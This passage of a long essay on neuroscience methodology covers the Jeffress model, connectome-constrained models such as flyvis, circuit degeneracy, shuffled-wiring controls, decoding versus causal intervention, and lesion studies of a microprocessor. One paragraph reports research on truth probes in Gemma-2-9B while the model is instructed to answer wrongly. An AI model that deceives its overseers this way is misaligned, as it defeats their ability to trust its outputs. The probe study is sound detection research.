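The Jeffress model has lasted, whether or not it overrode the evidence. *A common periodic representation of interaural time differences in mammalian cortex* (2018) describes seven decades of research under its strong influence. *A Functional Spiking Neural Network of Ultra Compact Neurons* (2021), an engineering paper, introduces it as a description of the brain's system without distinguishing owls from mammals. Researchers also added mechanisms when the original ones fell short. *Microseconds Matter* (2010) reports that the lengths of reconstructed axons in the cat could not account for the spread of best delays, so Karino and colleagues suggested that something else contributes. *Asymmetric Excitatory Synaptic Dynamics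 Underlie Interaural Time Difference Processing* (2010) proposes that the synapses serving each ear differ in timing.

Some of these additions are justified. Researchers can measure axon diameters and synaptic timing directly, and in owls and chickens differences in signal speed appear to compensate for differences in axon length. But when the proposed mechanism changes, the claim should change too. Coincidence detection is well supported in mammals. However, if synapses supply the delays, axonal delay lines do not play the role Jeffress proposed, and if most best delays lie outside the natural range, the place code is doubtful too. Calling whatever remains the "Jeffress model" makes it hard to notice how much of the original model has been dropped.

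In defence of Jeffress's model, it was specific enough to be proved wrong. Physiologists knew which delays to measure because Jeffress had said where they should be. The owl result holds regardless of what is found in mammals. According to the 2014 study of the neural code for auditory space, the best code depends on sound frequency and head size, so a circuit that suits an owl may not suit a gerbil.

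### A prediction that could have failed

An analogy helps to gather evidence when it leads to a measurement that could contradict it and for which the closest rival explanation predicts a different result. Calling a circuit a "computer" rarely leads to such a measurement, but predicting how far apart the peaks of two activity patterns should be can provide a very good test.

Halassa's account of a navigation circuit in the fruit fly gives an example. A fly in a crosswind may face one way and move another, so it has to combine its heading with its direction of motion relative to its body. Lyu, Abbott and Maimon studied how it does so in a region called the fan-shaped body. Imaging showed four groups of input neurons whose activity forms a wave across the region. The height $A_i$ of each wave depends on how the fly is moving relative to its body, and the position $\phi_i$ of its peak represents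 a direction. Electrical engineers add waves of this sort by treating them as arrows, or phasors:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} A_i\cos(\theta-\phi_i) = R\cos(\theta-\Phi)$$

Here $\theta$ is the position across the region, and $R$ and $\Phi$ are the length and direction of the arrow formed by laying the four arrows end to end. If the output neurons add the waves, the peak of their activity should point in the direction the fly is travelling through the world.

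This works only if the wiring shifts each wave by the right angle. Suppose two waves of equal height should sit 45 degrees to the left and right of the fly's heading, so that their sum points straight ahead. If the wiring put one of them at 60 degrees instead, the sum would point 7.5 degrees toward that side. The model therefore required particular offsets in the anatomy, and the connectome of part of the fly's brain matched them.

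Lyu, Abbott and Maimon borrowed their mathematics from engineering as freely as Gallistel borrowed addressable memory, but they also said where the borrowed operation had to appear in the wiring and how far off it could be. Halassa overstates the evidence from the wiring by calling the connectome "the proof" that the circuit does this computation. The connectome was public in 2020, two years before Lyu, Abbott and Maimon published, so, unlike Jeffress, the researchers were not predicting unseen data. The wiring shows the offsets, but recordings from living flies were needed to show that waves of the right shape and height arrive there.

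## What a wiring diagram alone shows about function

Lyu, Abbott and Maimon looked for particular angles in the fly's wiring because they already had a hypothesis about what the circuit computes. Now that complete connectomes exist, researchers often start from the wiring diagram instead and try to infer the computation. How much they can infer depends on what the diagram leaves out and whether other evidence can supply it.

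### What a connectome fixes and what it omits

A connectome shows which neurons are connected and by how many synapses, but not how readily each neuron fires (its excitability), how strongly one synapse affects the receiving neuron (its gain), or how quickly a neuron's activity builds up and dies away (its time constant). It also omits how synapses change with experience (plasticity) and how chemicals such as dopamine temporarily alter the behavior of neurons and synapses (neuromodulation).

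Simulating a connectome requires assumptions about what the wiring diagram leaves out. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, points out that modellers scale connection strength by synapse count, although nobody has established the relation between the two and it is probably not linear. Wrongly predicting a neuron's transmitter can also turn excitation into inhibition in the model. The simulation also represents only one brain state, while a living brain keeps changing state.

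Changes in a circuit's state can alter what it does without changing its wiring. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) models networks that produce rhythmic movements. In the model, every connection stays fixed, and the network switches rhythms through changes in the neurons alone.

### Two neurons, three behaviours

Two units that inhibit each other can act as a one-bit memory, as the discussion of Gallistel's argument showed. But a pair of neurons with exactly the same diagram can also produce a rhythm. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the neurons' firing rates, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neuron 1 follows

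$$\tau\,\frac{dr_1}{dt} = -r_1 + \big[\,b - g\,r_2 - k\,a_1\,\big]_0^1, \qquad \tau_a\,\frac{da_1}{dt} = -a_1 + r_1$$

and neuron 2 follows the same equations with the labels exchanged. The bracket means that a total below 0 counts as 0 and a total above 1 counts as 1. The constant $b$ is a steady drive, $g$ is the strength of the inhibition, and $a_1$ is fatigue, which builds up while the neuron fires and fades while it is silent. The constant $k$ sets how much fatigue reduces firing. A connectome would show the two inhibitory connections and their synapse counts. It would not show $b$, $k$ or either time constant, and it would not give the strength per synapse that turns a count into $g$.

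Suppose that $b = 1$, that firing rates adjust within about 10 milliseconds ($\tau$), and that fatigue takes about a second ($\tau_a$).

| Inhibition $g$ | Fatigue $k$ | What the pair does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | One neuron stays active and the other silent until a pulse reverses them |
| 2 | 2 | The neurons take turns |
| 0.5 | 0 | Both settle at two-thirds of their maximum rate |

With strong inhibition and no fatigue, the pair is a switch. If neuron 1 fires at rate 1, neuron 2 receives a net input of $1 - 2 = -1$ and stays silent, so it doesn't inhibit neuron 1. The state in which neuron 2 fires and neuron 1 is silent is equally stable.

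Adding fatigue makes both arrangements unstable. While neuron 1 is the only one firing, its rate falls to $1 - 2a_1$ as it tires. If neuron 2 is fresh, it receives

$$1 - 2(1 - 2a_1) = 4a_1 - 1$$

which becomes positive once $a_1$ passes 0.25. Neuron 2 then begins to fire and inhibits neuron 1, which weakens the inhibition on neuron 2 and lets it take over. Soon neuron 2 tires and the process runs in reverse. After the first few turns, each neuron is active for a little under a second at a time.

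A neuron that fires alone eventually settles at a rate of $1/(1+k)$, which keeps its partner silent only if $g$ is at least $1 + k$. At $g = 2$, the pair can therefore hold a state if $k$ is below 1 and must alternate if $k$ is above 1. Recording either neuron for a few seconds would distinguish the switch from the oscillator, but even a perfect measurement of the synapses, including their strength, would not, because the difference lies inside the neurons.

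Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2011), in *Analyzing how neuronal parameters influence network activity*, describe two pairs of mutually inhibiting leech neurons whose alternating bursts underlie the rhythm that controls the heartbeat. They modelled such a pair and varied eight properties of its neurons and synapses in every combination. In *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity* (2012), they sorted the resulting 10,321,920 versions into ten groups by activity. Some were silent, some fired steadily, and in some the two neurons behaved differently from each other.

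A wiring diagram also doesn't specify a circuit's input, which can change how the circuit behaves. *Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs* (Dehghani, 2026) analyses a model of two competing groups of neurons that share a source of inhibition. Under any constant input, the model settles into a fixed state. But if the input alternates between balanced and favouring the first group, that group stays active while the shared inhibition turns on and off. Tests that use only constant inputs would not reveal this cycle.

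### Many settings, one rhythm

In the two-neuron example, one diagram allows several functions. In the opposite case, called degeneracy, very different circuits produce almost the same activity. The best-known evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls a crustacean's stomach. One of its circuits generates the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in the order PD, LP, PY.

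Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, built a three-cell model of this circuit with seven inhibitory synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, including zero, and chose each cell from five or six versions that behaved like the isolated biological neuron. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations, and about 20% produced bursts in the right order. They then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. To pass, a model had to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on each of 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the gaps between bursts. Of all the circuits simulated, 452,516 (2.2%) passed.

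These circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero. The rhythm constrained only the seventh synapse, from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits that passed. This synapse is also weak in the animal.

Another result from the same database matters more to someone reading a connectome. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synaptic strengths but different neurons. In the first, LP fires continuously while the other cells are silent. The second bursts irregularly, and in the third PY bursts only on every second cycle. In the fourth, LP and PY fire in the wrong order, and the fifth produces the normal sequence.

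Many model circuits could produce the rhythm, but this doesn't show that the circuits of real animals vary as widely. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can settle how nervous systems are built. Their objection is reasonable, but Prinz and colleagues also cite measurements from real neurons, in which the electrical properties of the same identified neuron differed several-fold between animals. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, then tested experimentally how far synapses can make up for such differences.

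Parameters also varied widely in later models. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model pyloric circuits that all start and end their bursts in the same order, yet seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the permitted range. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, which studies a similar model, suggests that intrinsic conductances, which are missing from a connectome, may matter more for this rhythm than synaptic ones.

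Circuits that look alike under normal conditions may react differently when disturbed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* suggests one way to expose these hidden differences, which is to inject current into an oscillating network and measure how far its rhythm shifts, since the shift carries information about the connections. Prinz and colleagues say that fewer of their circuits might have passed if they had also required the circuits to work under several neuromodulators.

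### How much a few recordings add

It may not be necessary to measure every missing property of every neuron, which nobody can do. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how to combine a connectome with recordings of activity. The fuller account of their theory, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, uses pairs of artificial networks. The teacher network stands for the brain. The student network has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, and the researchers train it to reproduce the teacher's activity.

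When a student network had only the connectome and the teacher network's task, its activity often differed from the teacher's. Recordings from a small, well-chosen set of the teacher's neurons could remove this ambiguity, so that the student also predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons. The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns it contains.

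The connectome makes this possible because it leaves few unknowns. A network of 1,000 neurons has a million possible connection strengths. If the connectome supplied all of them and each neuron had two unknown properties, only 2,000 unknown numbers would remain. Each recorded neuron would help constrain many of these, because its activity depends on the neurons that feed it through known connections. The argument depends on the map being accurate and the model using the right kind of equations.

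Recordings without wiring can also mislead. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) describes a deep network that correctly predicted how cells in the retina respond when one flash in a regular series is missing. Its structure suggested that the response comes from several types of bipolar cell converging on one output cell. Later work found that the key component was an amacrine cell, an inhibitory cell whose synapses weaken with use. Virgili and Marre think connectomes could help prevent such mistakes by limiting models to connections that exist.

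### A model of the fly's motion pathway

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built the most developed model of this type, known as flyvis. It covers 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's brain that processes motion, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. In simplified notation, the voltage $V_i$ of each neuron follows

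$$\tau_i\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j s_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,\max(V_j, 0) + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the input from light. The connectome supplies $N_{ij}$, the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and data on transmitters and receptors supply the sign $s_{ij}$. The time constant $\tau_i$, the resting voltage $V_i^{\text{rest}}$ and the strength per synapse $\alpha_{ij}$ are unknown. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all cells of one type share these values, which left 734 numbers to find. Without the connectome there would have been more than a million.

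Lappalainen and colleagues found these numbers by training the model to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction of motion at each point in a film. A small additional network, the decoder, turned the activity of the model's neurons into an estimate. The decoder received only the activity at a single moment, so it could not detect motion by itself. They used no recordings of neural activity for training, so they could compare the results with recordings afterwards. They trained 50 models on the same connectome to see whether different solutions would emerge.

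Some cells in the visual system respond more to brightening and others to darkening. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 of the cell types, and the median prediction of the 50 models was right for all of them. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges, and that the cells that give them input don't prefer any direction of motion. In all, Lappalainen and colleagues compared the models with results from 26 studies.

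The researchers then removed parts of the evidence to see which predictions failed. Models with the full connectome but random values for the 734 numbers still predicted preferences for brightening or darkening well, but they predicted direction selectivity poorly. Trained models needed the signs of the connections to get the brightness preferences right. Without synapse counts, trained models could predict that a cell is selective for direction, but not which direction it prefers. The wiring and its signs are therefore almost enough to infer brightness preferences, while inferences about direction selectivity also depend on synapse counts and the task.

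The training task is substantial evidence in addition to the wiring diagram. Lappalainen and colleagues knew what to train the model to do because earlier experiments had shown that these neurons process motion. With an unfamiliar circuit, a researcher would have to guess the task.

Even with the wiring, the signs and the task, the 50 models disagreed about some cells. T4c, a subtype of T4, prefers upward motion in the fly. The models fell into three clusters:

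| T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| Has no preferred direction | 5.357 |

The first two errors differ by less than half a percent. For comparison, *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) reports an error of 5.77 for a model that always outputs no motion. Across the ensemble, models with lower error tended to have more realistic tuning, so error on the task gives some evidence about mechanism. But a gap of 0.019 is a weak reason to prefer one mechanism to another.

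The clusters use different mechanisms. In the upward models, cells called Mi4 respond to brightening and cells called Mi9 to darkening, as they do in the fly. In the downward models, these preferences are reversed. Wiring and task alone do not determine which mechanism the fly uses, but an experimenter can rule out the downward models by recording Mi4, Mi9 or T4c.

Sparse wiring may help explain why flyvis worked so well. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave a second network the first one's connections, but not their strengths, and trained it on the same task. The correlation between the two networks' activity was 0.85 when only 10% of possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. Adding noisy estimates of the strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases. A densely connected circuit whose synapse counts are a poor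 guide to connection strength would be a much harder case than the fly's visual system.

### One connectome, fifty circuits

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) examined how much conclusions about mechanism vary among the 50 released flyvis models. Dhawan silenced cell types in all 50 models and, in ten of them, also intervened on the 604 connection classes, each containing every connection from one cell type to another.

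The main test was a search for small sets of cell types that keep T4 and T5 selective for direction when nearly everything else is silent. Dhawan measured selectivity as

$$\text{DSI} = \frac{R_{\text{pref}} - R_{\text{null}}}{|R_{\text{pref}}| + |R_{\text{null}}|}$$

where $R_{\text{pref}}$ and $R_{\text{null}}$ are a cell's responses to motion in its preferred direction and in the opposite one. T4 and T5 have four subtypes each. A set of cell types met the criterion if at least six of the eight subtypes kept half or more of their selectivity and a preferred direction within 45 degrees of the original. The search started with 21 cell types, including the light receptors and T4 and T5 themselves, then added others one at a time.

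It met the criterion in 25 of the 50 models, after a median of seven additions. The cell type Mi1 appeared in all 25 sets, but Mi4 appeared in only 17. Lappalainen and colleagues had traced T4's direction selectivity in the best-performing cluster of models mainly to the timing of inhibition from Mi4, so some of the other models probably rely on a different source. When Dhawan kept only the cell types that anatomists assign to the motion pathway, just four models met the criterion.

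These figures don't show that half of the models lack a compact circuit, because a search that adds one type at a time can miss combinations that work only together. The criterion is also lenient. It compares each model with itself rather than with the fly, and only 190 of the 400 preferred directions in the intact models were within 45 degrees of the real ones, where chance would give about 100. It also sets no limit on how large the responses may become. When Dhawan added one for six of the successful sets, only two still passed. It is safest not to generalize from a circuit found in one flyvis model until someone has checked the others.

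Silencing T4 and T5 also gave mixed results. In 40 models, the motion estimate matched the intact model's on at most two of eight test clips. Eight models still matched on three or four clips, and two matched on six. T4 and T5 also supply eight of the decoder's 34 inputs, so part of the damage may be to the decoder rather than the circuit.

Dhawan also compared flyvis with ordinary image-processing networks trained on the same task without a connectome. Both kinds responded to an illusion called reverse-phi, in which a pattern appears to move backwards because its contrast flips at every step, so the illusion provides no evidence that the connectome makes flyvis behave like a fly. Neither kind reproduced the way flies turn in response to certain stationary patterns of shading.

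The circuit researchers find depends on the task as well as the model. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, looked for sets of neurons sufficient for a behaviour in a simulator built from a connectome. They confirmed that a published circuit of 148 neurons is enough for walking, and that removing any one of its three interneurons, the cells that link its inputs to its motor neurons, makes the simulated rhythm fail. When they changed only the task, their best solutions for the two tasks had 155 and 149 neurons, most of which were inputs and outputs that the search had to keep. Of the 11 neurons the search was free to choose, the solutions shared three.

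### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

Researchers often argue that a circuit's wiring matters for its function by comparing it with null wirings, which are shuffled or rewired versions of the same connectome. If the model with the real wiring performs better, they credit the wiring. Liu's study shows how much this conclusion can depend on the physiological settings, the values a modeller chooses for everything the connectome omits. It compares three protocols:

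- In shared tuning, the modeller keeps the settings at which the real wiring performs well and uses the same settings for the null wirings. This is the usual practice.
- In separate tuning, the modeller finds the best settings for each wiring.
- In constrained tuning, the modeller also finds the best settings for each wiring, but only among those that independent measurements of the animal allow.

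Shared tuning favours the real wiring even when the wirings are equally good. Performance varies from one setting to another, partly by luck. Keeping only the settings where the real wiring did well keeps its lucky results but not those of the null wiring. If the selection uses the performance score itself and the scores follow bell curves, the expected size of this false advantage is

$$\text{bias} = \sigma\,(1-\rho)\,\lambda$$

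Here $\sigma$ is how widely scores vary across settings, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and $\lambda$ grows as the modeller keeps fewer settings. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.5, keeping the best half of the settings gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.8 and a bias of 0.04. Keeping only the best tenth gives a $\lambda$ of about 1.75 and a bias of 0.09.

Liu used flyvis to demonstrate the problem. Reversing every spatial offset in its connectome rotates the network by 180 degrees, and the mirrored network should be able to estimate motion almost as well as the original. Liu showed that its error can typically come within 0.07 of the original's. But when the mirrored wiring used settings and a decoder trained for the original, its median error was 7.01, compared with 5.25 for the original wiring and 5.74 for a wiring with scrambled spatial patterns. The mirrored wiring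 did worse than the scrambled one in all 50 models, and it still did worse after Liu trained five of them for another 20,000 rounds. The test had therefore measured how well the settings suited each wiring rather than what each wiring could do.

The mushroom body, an insect brain region that learns about smells, shows how a biological conclusion can change. Neurons called Kenyon cells represent an odour and send signals through their connections to output neurons. Dopamine from other neurons weakens these connections when reward or punishment follows the odour. Liu built a model from the fly connectome and had it learn 60 odours in sequence. For the null wiring, Liu shuffled the outputs of the Kenyon cells across their three subtypes.

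| Protocol | Accuracy with real wiring minus accuracy with shuffled wiring |
|---|---|
| Shared tuning | +0.09 |
| Separate tuning | +0.09 |
| Constrained tuning | −0.09 |

Tuning each model separately is the standard way to make comparisons fair in machine learning, but it didn't help here. The result depended on the share of active Kenyon cells belonging to one subtype, α′β′. Below about 15%, the real wiring performed better. Above about 22%, the shuffled wiring tended to perform better, though this result was less certain. The real-wiring model learned best when few α′β′ cells were active, so tuning it for performance selected settings that favoured the real wiring. The α′β′ cells make up 17.7% of Kenyon cells and are reportedly the most excitable subtype, so in the constrained protocol Liu required them to make up at least 17.7% of the active cells.

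These results don't show that the fly would learn better with shuffled wiring. Imaging suggests that a typical odour activates about 10% of the 1,771 αβ cells, 30% of the 917 α′β′ cells and 7% of the 2,489 γ cells. Those percentages give roughly 177, 275 and 174 cells, so α′β′ cells make up about 44% of the active cells. At shares around this value, the real-wiring model met Liu's standard for learning at only one of 120 settings, and its accuracy was close to chance. Since flies do learn about odours, the model probably lacks something important, or its task differs too much from what the fly does. Until we know which, neither +0.09 nor −0.09 is good evidence about the fly.

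Some claims held under every protocol that Liu could apply. In the fly, separate groups of dopamine neurons signal reward and punishment. The model learned better with this separation than when Liu mixed the two groups' connections, by 0.22 under both shared and constrained tuning and by 0.40 under separate tuning. The mixed wiring did not do better at any setting.

The other robust result concerns the fly's compass, in which a bump of activity on a ring of neurons represents the fly's heading and persists in darkness. Liu simulated 400 settings. The real wiring held a bump in 42% of them, while fully rewired versions never did. With separate tuning, the real wiring scored 0.88 for memory and the fully rewired versions scored below 0.29. Wirings with only one set of connections shuffled reached 0.70 or 0.75, so the overall layout of the ring seems to matter more than any one part of it. There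 were no independent data for constrained tuning here. Liu also notes that shuffled wiring can hold a heading if a modeller trains each neuron's gain separately, though not as a bump on a ring. The result therefore supports the claim that this mechanism needs the ring's layout, but not the broader claim that no other wiring could remember a heading.

### What wiring rules out and what it ranks

A wiring diagram is better evidence against a mechanism than for one, because a missing connection rules out every mechanism that requires it. For example, if neuron 2 has no path back to neuron 1, the pair can't be a switch based on mutual inhibition, whatever the gains and time constants are.

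Flyvis is a larger example. A cell that computes the direction of motion from inputs that have no preferred direction must receive signals from more than one point in the visual field, arranged asymmetrically. Lappalainen and colleagues estimated that 19 of the cell types have such inputs, which is a reason to rule out the others as places where direction is first computed. But their models predicted that only 12 of the 19 are selective for motion, which suggests that the required wiring is not sufficient.

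The absence of a connection is weaker evidence against a mechanism when the wiring diagram is incomplete. Neurons also influence one another through electrical synapses and through chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse, and a wiring diagram may omit both. Researchers who discard connections of fewer than five synapses may discard real ones. Before ruling out a mechanism, they should check that the connection it needs is absent from the unfiltered data and that the signal couldn't travel another way.

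Wiring can also suggest which positive hypotheses to test first. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the fly connectome to predict that six cell types represent the local orientation of what the fly sees, such as the tilt of an edge. Seung worked out from the connections which part of the visual field should affect each cell, and offered the results for experimenters to test. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* applies the same approach to the effectome, a map of how strongly each neuron causally influences the others. In a simple model of the connectome's dynamics, some small groups of neurons operate almost independently, so stimulating one group should have little effect outside it. Experimenters could start with those groups instead of testing neurons at random.

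Researchers can use models to rank measurements in the same way. Liu took eight claims about the mushroom body and the compass and checked whether measuring any single unknown property could reverse them. Among 52 pairs of a claim and a property, measuring the property could reverse the claim in only two, and both involved the share of α′β′ cells. An experimenter with time for one measurement would know to choose that share, but it has already been measured, and the model needs work instead.

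## What decoding and damage show about a part's role

A wiring diagram can suggest which part of a circuit to study. To find out what the part does, researchers usually record its activity or disable it. Even with perfect measurements, they may be able to decode a variable from the part that the network doesn't use. Likewise, disabling the part can abolish a behaviour that the part doesn't perform, or change nothing even though the part is involved in the behaviour.

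### Decodable but unused

The clearest counterexamples come from small networks trained on tasks whose variables researchers can compute exactly. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as `([{}])`. To predict a closing bracket, a model must identify the most recently opened bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. Two other quantities also describe the nesting. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, and distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs.

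Sharma and colleagues could decode all three from the models' activity. Removing the residual stream directions that their probes used to decode depth and distance barely changed accuracy. But when they blocked attention from a closing bracket to the top of the stack, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 0.967, to almost zero. Blocking a random attention link lowered it by only 0.014.

Sharma and colleagues intervened on the quantities from which a model computes its attention and found that depth and distance both help it find the right bracket. The removal experiment therefore shows only that the model does not need those particular directions at that point in the network, not that depth and distance have no role in these models.

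*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case from vision. Grootswagers and colleagues could decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Even these signals might not be the ones people use to categorise it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies counting in vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches. In the middle layers, swapping the activity of the tokens for objects changed the model's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could decode the count from those tokens, but swapping their activity no longer changed the answer, so someone who relied on decoding would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong layer.

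The same problem affects probes that might one day detect dishonest models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to answer factual questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, here of 16,384. If $h$ is the activity, $w$ the probe's weights, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its current strength, the probe's output is

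$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways: by the probe's measure, the size of $w \cdot d_i$, and by how much a small change in each feature shifts the model's output toward "True" or "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

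Part of this gap arises because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their influence on the output. The gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Another part arises because the probe ranking ignores each feature's activity, $f_i$. A feature can point in exactly the probe's direction and still have little effect if it is rarely active. When they took activity into account, the features they picked from the probe flipped 17.6% of answers instead of 6.1%. A probe can therefore help find what a model uses, but only an intervention can confirm it.

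### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Sharma and colleagues knew which variables their task involved, but neuroscientists rarely know this about a brain, so they can't easily tell when a method has given a wrong result. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording therefore applied neuroscience's methods to a device that engineers already understand completely.

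Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's video game console. The Visual6502 group had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulator that tracks the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording therefore had a perfect connectome and could record from everything at once. For behaviours, they used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and simulated ten seconds of each without player input.

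Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes a value stored in a register or communicates with the outside. An arithmetic unit adds the stored values using adders, which are circuits made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this hierarchy the standard methods would recover.

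In the lesion experiment, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

The chip has no parts for particular games, although the usual reasoning would label some of the 186 transistors in the second row "Donkey Kong transistors". Its transistors belong to general circuits such as adders, and one of them may matter to a single game just because only that game's code needs it before the first frame. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game depends on, but not what any transistor does. Forcing a transistor on is also different from removing it, because a stuck transistor may send wrong signals to parts that would otherwise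 work.

The other analyses found real structure in the chip too, but little that would help someone explain it.

| Analysis | What it recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups with real uses, such as holding a value or inverting a signal | How the groups work together to execute an instruction |
| Tuning, or how often a transistor switches on at each brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences | The five that Jonas and Kording illustrate have no direct connection with brightness |
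| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs and strong ones across the group, as in brains | What the transistors compute |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The decoder affects the status bits, and the registers affect the accumulator | In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
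| Reducing all activity to six patterns | The clock signal and the switch between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes information |

The tuning result is a decoding failure of the kind described above. Jonas and Kording think the tuned transistors probably reflected differences between stages of the game, which also differ in brightness.

### Objections to the microprocessor study

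Some people who heard Jonas present the study complained that it attacked a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. But Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thought the study put into words what most thoughtful people already believed.

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Science News that the comparison with a chip was misleading because brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, rewire themselves as they learn, and don't separate software from hardware. The first two differences are weak objections, since they make lesions harder to interpret in a brain than in a chip. The third is a stronger objection, because any program can run on a 6502, so the chip has no part specialised for Donkey Kong that a lesion could reveal. Evolution may well have given brains parts specialised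 for recognising faces or producing songs, and lesions could reveal those.

Starting a video game is also a poor choice of behaviour, because it involves so much of the chip. Jonas and Kording accept this and say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. But they argue that neuroscientists have the same problem, since hardly any task engages only one computation in the brain.

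Classifying the mistakes that damage causes can be more informative than recording only success or failure, but it has limits. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) disrupted layers of a model that can name pictures and complete sentences, then sorted its mistakes into the categories that clinicians use for stroke patients. A statistical model trained on patient data predicted where brain damage would cause such mistakes. The predictions matched the real lesions of patients with similar errors better than chance in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence-completion conditions. Fridriksson and colleagues warn that this doesn't imply a shared mechanism. A model and a patient may both say "goat" for a picture of a sheep, but for different reasons.

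The remaining objection is that Jonas and Kording left out better methods. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points out that they never tried stimulation. An experimenter who sets a transistor's inputs and measures its output will soon learn how it works. Doing the same with small groups of transistors would identify logic gates, and then adders. This seems right for a chip, and it shows that particular methods failed, not experiments in general. In a brain, though, the experimenter would first have to know which neurons make up a module, and Benster acknowledges that nobody knows whether brains are organised into modules.

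Researchers still have good reason to follow Jonas and Kording's advice and test their methods on systems they already understand, because otherwise nobody can check the answers. Artificial neural networks usually lack a known answer too, as *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) notes, even though they look more brain-like. The bracket models are a useful compromise, since the task at least makes the relevant variables explicit.

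### Damage that spreads

Neurologists use the term diaschisis when a lesion in one place disrupts activity somewhere else. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* cites it as a reason to doubt that damaging every element in turn will reveal what causes what. An experiment on songbirds shows that this effect can be badly misleading.

A male zebra finch learns a courtship song when young and repeats it with little change as an adult. A brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another area, HVC, which controls the song's timing. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues injected Nif with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into something like a young bird's babbling. The same dose injected above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so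 leakage into HVC did not explain the disruption. Taken alone, these results would suggest that Nif helps to produce the song.

Yet when Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds sang normally as soon as they resumed singing, two days after surgery. They had not sung in between, so they could not have relearned the song through practice.

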